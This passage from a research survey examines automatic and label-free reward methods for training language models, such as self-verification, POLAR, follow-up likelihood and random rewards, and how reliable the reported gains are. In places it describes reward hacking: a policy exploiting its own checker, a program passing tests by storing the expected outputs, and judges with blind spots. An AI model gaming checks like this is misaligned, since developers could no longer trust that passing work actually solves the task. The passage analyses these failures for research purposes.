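Some tasks allow a much stronger check than reconstruction because software can verify an answer far more easily than a model can find it. Software can test a proposed integral numerically at a few points, run a program against its tests, or check a formal proof in a language such as Lean.

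Absolute Zero, a 2025 system that trains models on coding tasks, uses this difference to avoid needing human-written problems and solutions. According to He and colleagues, it creates correct reference solutions by executing code, and its only reward comes from tests. For example, running a program on a chosen input gives an output that is correct by definition, and a model can then practise predicting that output. *Survive or Collapse* supports this kind of design, since accuracy in its experiments stayed high when a filter ran the code before a task entered training.

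He and colleagues also tested whether a model could check its own answers. Two small base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, wrote solutions to 4,000 Countdown number puzzles and then, when prompted, judged each one true or false. The researchers compared rewards based on these verdicts with rewards based on average log probability, a measure of confidence, and with rewards from a program that checked the arithmetic exactly.

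Both models became more accurate on held-out puzzles with self-verification than with the confidence reward. Around step 200, the model's verdicts became less accurate. He and colleagues attribute this to the policy trying to exploit the checker. The verdicts then improved again, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. The collapse seen with confidence rewards didn't occur.

This is encouraging, but it shows less about external checks than He and colleagues suggest. They class self-verification as an external reward, but the model being trained was also the checker, so the standard it applied could change during training. Its accuracy as a checker settled somewhat above 50%, far below a program's. Countdown also suits self-verification unusually well because its solutions are easy to check.

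The wording of the checking prompt also mattered for the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, which improved with only one of the two prompts tested. The prompt that failed was adapted from RLSR, earlier work on the same kind of puzzle. The successful prompt was more detailed and included instructions to reject anything that wasn't valid arithmetic and not to look for a new solution. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions improved with both prompts, from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. Self-verification therefore seems to need some earlier training in following instructions, which often uses human examples.

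### Pretraining a reward model without human comparisons

A program can't check a story or a piece of advice against a correct answer. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose pretraining reward models for such tasks to predict whether the same language model wrote two answers. Software can record which model wrote each answer, so it can produce as many labels as developers want.

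Their method, POLAR, gives the reward model a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate to score. In pretraining, the reference a₁ and one candidate, a₂, come from the same language model, and another candidate, b, comes from a different one. The loss is

loss = −log σ(r(a₁, a₂) − r(a₁, b))

where r(a₁, a₂) is the score of a₂ with a₁ as the reference, and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Training therefore raises the score of an answer when its writer matches the writer of the reference.

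To explain why this could help a model recognise good answers, Dou and colleagues use the same link between rewards and probabilities as DPO. An answer's reward is high if the best policy under a KL penalty is much more likely to give it than the starting policy is. A model that can recognise the best policy's answers could therefore supply a useful reward.

The argument doesn't establish which policy is best, so people are still needed to decide that. After pretraining, annotators rank three answers to each prompt, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst when the best is the reference. Training a policy then requires a reference answer to every prompt, written by a person or a strong language model. If the reference is poor, POLAR will reward answers that are poor in the same way. The reward model might also recognise a writer by formatting or recurring phrases,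 which are weak evidence of quality.

POLAR worked well in practice. With a 7-billion-parameter POLAR reward model, Llama-3.1-8B's average on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4% to 56.3%. Training against WorldPM, a conventional reward model with 72 billion parameters, raised it only to 49.6%. To find out where the gains came from, Dou and colleagues removed parts of the method while training another policy, InternLM3-8B:

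| How the policy was trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.5% |
| Imitating the reference answers | 56.4% |
| Reward model with human rankings only | 59.7% |
| Reward model with human rankings and reference answers | 60.8% |
| Full POLAR, with pretraining | 63.2% |

Pretraining contributed 2.4 of the 6.7 points, but more than half of the gain came from the human rankings and the references. Imitating the references produced no gain, which suggests that the policy learns more when its own answers are compared with a reference than when it copies the reference.

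Reward models without the pretraining were competitive at predicting which answer people preferred, but produced worse policies. Similarly, POLAR's versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well, but the larger one produced better policies. As with Cooper's reward model, accuracy on a fixed test was a poor predictor of how well the reward would work in training.

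### Predicting what the user would say next

People often react to a bad answer by complaining and to a good one by saying thank you. In *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2025), a language model estimates how likely each reaction would be. The researchers wrote ten positive and ten negative follow-ups for each of three qualities: whether the answer shows understanding, is engaging, and follows instructions. For each quality, the score is

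score = average log P(positive follow-up) − average log P(negative follow-up)

with every probability conditional on the prompt and the answer. Averaging the three scores gives the reward.

Suppose the log probability of "That makes perfect sense!" is −9 after answer A and −10 after answer B, while the log probability of "That makes no sense!" is −12 after A and −11 after B. Subtracting the second log probability from the first gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, so A becomes the preferred answer. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the scorer, the method agreed with existing preference labels 66.4% of the time across eight datasets when it used both positive and negative follow-ups, but only 54.7% with the positive ones alone and 57.5% with the negative ones alone.

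ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million labelled comparisons, averaged 76.3% on seven of the eight datasets, leaving out one it had trained on. The gap also appeared when Zhang and colleagues used each method to choose pairs for DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.7% to 33.2% with follow-up scores and to 41.4% with ArmoRM. Qwen2-7B-Instruct got slightly worse after training on pairs chosen with its own follow-up scores.

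No real users took part, but human judgement still influenced the results in less visible ways. The researchers chose what a satisfied user would say, and the models that scored the follow-ups had already been trained on conversations and preference data. Performance improved to 71.0% when the researchers fine-tuned the Llama scorer on 100,000 pieces of written feedback that GPT-3.5 had rephrased to sound like user replies.

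The method has the same weakness as training on users' immediate reactions, because an accurate model of conversations will predict that some users say thank you for flattery or a confident wrong answer. Follow-ups about later results, such as "I tried this and it didn't work", might be more informative, but the scorer would have to predict whether the advice would work.

### Do these rewards improve with more data and computing power?

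He et al. argue that confidence rewards stop helping once they have sharpened what the model already knows, while external rewards can keep helping. A growing collection of text provides new evidence, and a compiler or proof checker is just as reliable when the policy writes more sophisticated answers.

The argument for automatic checks is strongest for proof checkers such as Lean, which applies the same rules to every proof, however capable the model that wrote it. But Lean only checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement it is given. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal proofs, trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language. If a translation changes the meaning of a problem, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

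Software tests are less dependable. A program that is supposed to sort any list could pass 20 tests by storing the 20 expected results. Like a frozen reward model, a test suite doesn't change during training, so a more capable policy may find more ways to pass it without solving the task.

For text prediction, compute limits scale long before the supply of text does. Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded the model for predicting just one token per document, and in their standard setting it wrote 16 separate chains of reasoning for that token, each up to 2,048 tokens long. This used about 35 times as much compute per input token as ordinary pretraining. Shorter reasoning would use less, but cutting the limit to 64 tokens reduced the average score from 42.2% to 11.5%, well below the model's score before this training.

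More computing power did improve prediction in Dong and colleagues' experiments, in a curve that they fitted to six points between 100 and 1,200 training steps. Dou and colleagues found a similar trend for POLAR, using reward models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters:

loss = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342)

C is the amount of compute, so using ten times as much reduces the loss by about 8%. The loss measures how well the reward model identifies which language model wrote an answer, not how well it agrees with people, so the curve can't show how much the policy's behaviour would improve with more compute.

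Better text prediction can conflict with what people want. If an article repeats the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains, the information-gain reward favours reasoning that leads to "10%". Training on more text would teach the model to predict such claims more accurately, but wouldn't teach it whether to repeat them to a user. The benchmarks for both text-prediction methods measure knowledge and reasoning, so they give little evidence about honesty, tact or respect for a user's wishes.

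Yang and colleagues point out that automatic rewards may still depend on references, rules and environments that people created. This work can be reused far more than a preference label, because one good test or formal rule can grade millions of answers. An error in it can also affect millions of answers, so developers have good reason to spend some of the labelling budget they save on checking the tests. For instance, experts could review a sample of programs that passed every test and look for any that the user would still reject.

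## How reliable are the reported gains?

Most experiments on these methods measure success with another model's judgements or a mathematics benchmark, and both can show gains that users wouldn't notice. The mathematics results are less reliable, because one of the most widely used models in this research improves by about 20 percentage points even when trained with random rewards. A gain of that size is therefore weak evidence that a new reward works.

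### When a model stands in for people

A gold reward model makes it practical to measure quality throughout training. In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, for example, one model labelled every comparison and then scored the policies as they changed. Such simulations can show how far a small reward model's scores drift from a larger one's, and which ways of retraining reduce the drift.

A simulation that scores answers with a gold reward model can't show whether people would like those answers. The gold model is itself fitted to preference data, so it has faults too. If the gold model and the small reward model both overrate long answers, training will make the answers longer, both scores will rise, and the researchers will record an improvement. They can detect only the faults that the two models don't share. Simulations of this kind therefore probably understate overoptimisation.

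Model judges have a similar weakness. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that rewards from an AI judge inherit its blind spots and style preferences. A judge that only grades the finished policy has the same problem. If the judge and the policy both learned the same popular myth, the judge will mark it correct. Length-adjusted win rates address length bias, but they don't remove a preference for confident wording or neat headings.

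High average agreement with people doesn't rule this out. Suppose people like the trained and untrained policies equally, and a judge agrees with them on 80% of pairs. The trained policy's measured win rate will still be about 50% if the judge's mistakes are random, but it will be 70% if they all favour that policy.

### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the improvement in mathematics depends on correct rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the rule that determined which responses received a reward of 1. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

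| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the original model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

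For the incorrect reward, training used only the problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. Many of those answers were nearly right, so the reward may still have favoured mostly sound reasoning. The reward also required an answer that software could read. Neither explanation applies to random rewards.

The team tested eight more models, and the results were very different for other model families. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, but the two OLMo models improved significantly only with correct answers. Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with random and incorrect rewards.

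Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL, the majority-vote method, on all ten models. It worked on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others. This conflicts with the results of Zuo and colleagues, who had reported gains on several other model families. Shao and colleagues used the original code and settings without tuning them for each new model, which may explain some of the failures.

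### What the random rewards changed

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict its output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28% without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35% without code, but only 28% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%.

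If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the change in how often the model used code would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain from random rewards. Something else must explain the rest, possibly reduced repetition, since rewarding the model only for not repeating itself also improved its scores.

The team tested the role of code by making each model start its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose to 64.4% without training, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the team rewarded only answers without code, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500.

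Random rewards favour no response over another on average, yet they can still push a model in one direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits each update. With their settings, training stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. A token at 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, but a token at 85% would reach it only at 102%, which is impossible, so the limit never applies. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and the model does more of what it already did. This helps if the model's existing behaviour is good, as it was for Qwen2.5-Math.

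When the researchers prevented clipping, random rewards didn't reliably improve performance, although some runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that two algorithms without the bias from clipping left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance flat under random rewards. GRPO raised performance with one random seed and lowered it with another, so a single run with random rewards isn't a dependable control.

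In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation. They prove limits on the size of the clipping effect and argue that it is too weak to teach the model anything directly. They say clipping makes the policy more confident, which helps only sometimes. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models. Some of their models had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, which may be why their Llama results differ from Shao and colleagues'.

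Majority voting still differs from a random reward. Wilson and colleagues show that, ignoring clipping, reversing a fraction ε of correct rewards at random shrinks the expected update to (1 − 2ε) of its original size. Reversing 20% therefore leaves 60% of the update, while reversing 50% makes the reward random and leaves nothing. Majority votes, by contrast, gave updates in almost the same direction as true answers did. But if the model is Qwen2.5-Math, researchers can't use a higher MATH-500 score to tell a useful reward from a useless one.

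Other experiments with Qwen models support the same conclusion. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on just eight maths problems, with correct rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 32 points. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles raised its score by 21 points. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 11 points from training on eight maths problems.

### Had the models seen the test?

A model can also score well because the test questions were in its pretraining text, a problem called contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) studied this with random rewards, reversed rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers have found substantial MATH-500 contamination in Qwen2.5-Math and suspect that random rewards mainly reinforce memorised solutions.

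The results on newer questions fit that suspicion. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each raised the score of Shao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewards based on correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the model's release, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewards based on correct answers had a clear advantage. Each test has 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one extra correct answer.

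But memorised answers can't fully explain the gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it wasn't simply recalling answers. When they told the same problem as a different story, it stopped using code. The model may have memorised methods for particular kinds of question as well as some of the answers. Chen and colleagues' gains on Llama are further evidence that contamination isn't the full explanation. Their QwQ results are weaker evidence, since QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen.

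*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This test assumes part of the conclusion, because a model that had learned something new would also show this change.

Even without contamination, these benchmarks leave little room to show new abilities. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models can solve nearly every question on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 given enough attempts, such as 1,024. A higher score on a single attempt therefore usually means that the model more often finds solutions it could already reach, which is useful but a smaller achievement than solving new problems.

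### Starting scores that were too low

A gain also looks larger if researchers underestimate the starting model's performance. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. In most of them, the starting scores were well below those in official releases or standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did in a proper test. Likely causes of the low starting scores include a poor prompt, an unsuitable sampling temperature and software that couldn't read the answers.

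For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they use a starting score of 64.3%. The table applies that figure to results for this model from several papers.

| Training | Reported start | Final score | Reported gain | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 46.7% | 83.4% | 36.7 | 19.1 |
| Correct answers (*Spurious Rewards*) | 49.4% | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Self-confidence (RLSC) | 51.4% | 72.6% | 21.2 | 8.3 |
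| Random rewards | 49.4% | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format reward | 49.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

These corrections are rough because the papers used different test settings. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning the trained models, whose scores might also have risen under better settings. Even after correction, training with TTRL or correct answers shows a substantial gain, but training with the format reward appears to have produced no improvement that a better prompt couldn't.

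*Spurious Rewards* gives evidence that the starting score is sensitive to the prompt. The same untrained model scored between 49.4% and 63.2% with four ordinary prompts, and 68.8% with a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before the question. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team highlighted this 19.4-point gain over the lowest score. It is nearly as large as the gain from 300 training steps with random rewards.

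The researchers also trained the model with several of these prompts. Three led to similar final scores despite different starting points. This suggests that a good prompt and reinforcement learning bring out much of the same ability. Shao and colleagues kept the 21.4-point figure in their February 2026 revision, but added that gains from random rewards can fail to "reflect genuine capability improvements".

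### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs. This can be misleading because a benchmark measures average performance, while training searches for the answers that the reward model scores highest.

Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary answers perfectly but gives its top score to one kind of bad answer, which the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. About one in 500 random pairs of the policy's answers will contain such an answer, so the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of these pairs could be 99.8%. If a developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be bad 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it will be bad 63% of the time.

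Accuracy was a poor guide in the experiments with POLAR and Cooper, where reward models with similar benchmark scores produced policies of different quality.

In the most informative comparison, Wilson and colleagues held the reward model's accuracy constant and found that errors favouring short answers misdirected the update, while random errors didn't. They measured single updates in mathematics, not the quality of finished chatbots. But their result explains why two reward models with the same accuracy could train very different policies, since one may make scattered mistakes while the other rewards the same bad habit on every prompt.

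A benchmark would probably be more useful if it also included the current policy's highest-scoring answers, because training is about to reinforce them. People would have to label new answers as the policy changed.

### What a fair test would include

A convincing test of a label-free or dynamic method would have these features:

1. **A properly measured start.** Researchers should give the untrained model a good prompt and a few worked examples before claiming that training improved it.
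2. **Equal computation.** The count should include every judge's output and every discarded sample. One rival should be the untrained model with more attempts per question. On MATH-500, a vote over 64 answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B already scores 66.4%.
3. **Several model families.** At least two should be unrelated to Qwen.
4. **A random-reward control.** The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this. Oertell and colleagues' results suggest using several seeds.
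5. **Long training.** Some label-free rewards failed only after 500 or 1,000 steps, so researchers should go further and report the final score as well as the best one.
6. **Fresh human judgements.** These should play no part in training, in choosing prompts or in deciding when to stop. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 14 points either way. Reliably distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 800.
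7. **A count of all human input.** This includes questions, reference answers, written principles and any rankings that helped to choose a grading prompt.

The table applies the last six to four methods. The self-certainty column covers Intuitor and later tests of the same reward.

| Feature | Repeated labelling (Wolf and colleagues) | Self-rewarding (Yuan and colleagues) | Self-certainty (Zhao and colleagues) | Internal Coherence Maximization (Wen and colleagues) |
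|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal computation | Policy training only | No | Same settings as training on correct answers | Policy training only |
| Several families | No, only Pythia | No, only Llama 2 | Qwen, Llama and OLMo | Llama and Claude |
| Random control | No | No | Single updates only | Random labels in prompts |
| Long training | Four rounds of 6,000 steps | Three rounds | Yes; it collapsed in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried | One run of 250,000 episodes |
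| Fresh human judgements | None | Blind ratings on 50 prompts | None | Existing human labels, but none for the assistant |
| Human input | Simulated labels every round | 4,830 seed examples | 7,500 maths questions | Prompts, a stated goal and a rule about contradictions |

Shrivastava and colleagues provided the random control for Internal Coherence Maximization by using examples with random labels. Without that control, the search would have seemed responsible for much of the gain that came from the examples alone.

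The bottom row leaves out human work that went into other models. For instance, the self-rewarding method used a Llama 2 chat model to write its new prompts, and Meta had collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train its chat models. The 4,830 seed examples are only a small part of the human judgement behind that result.
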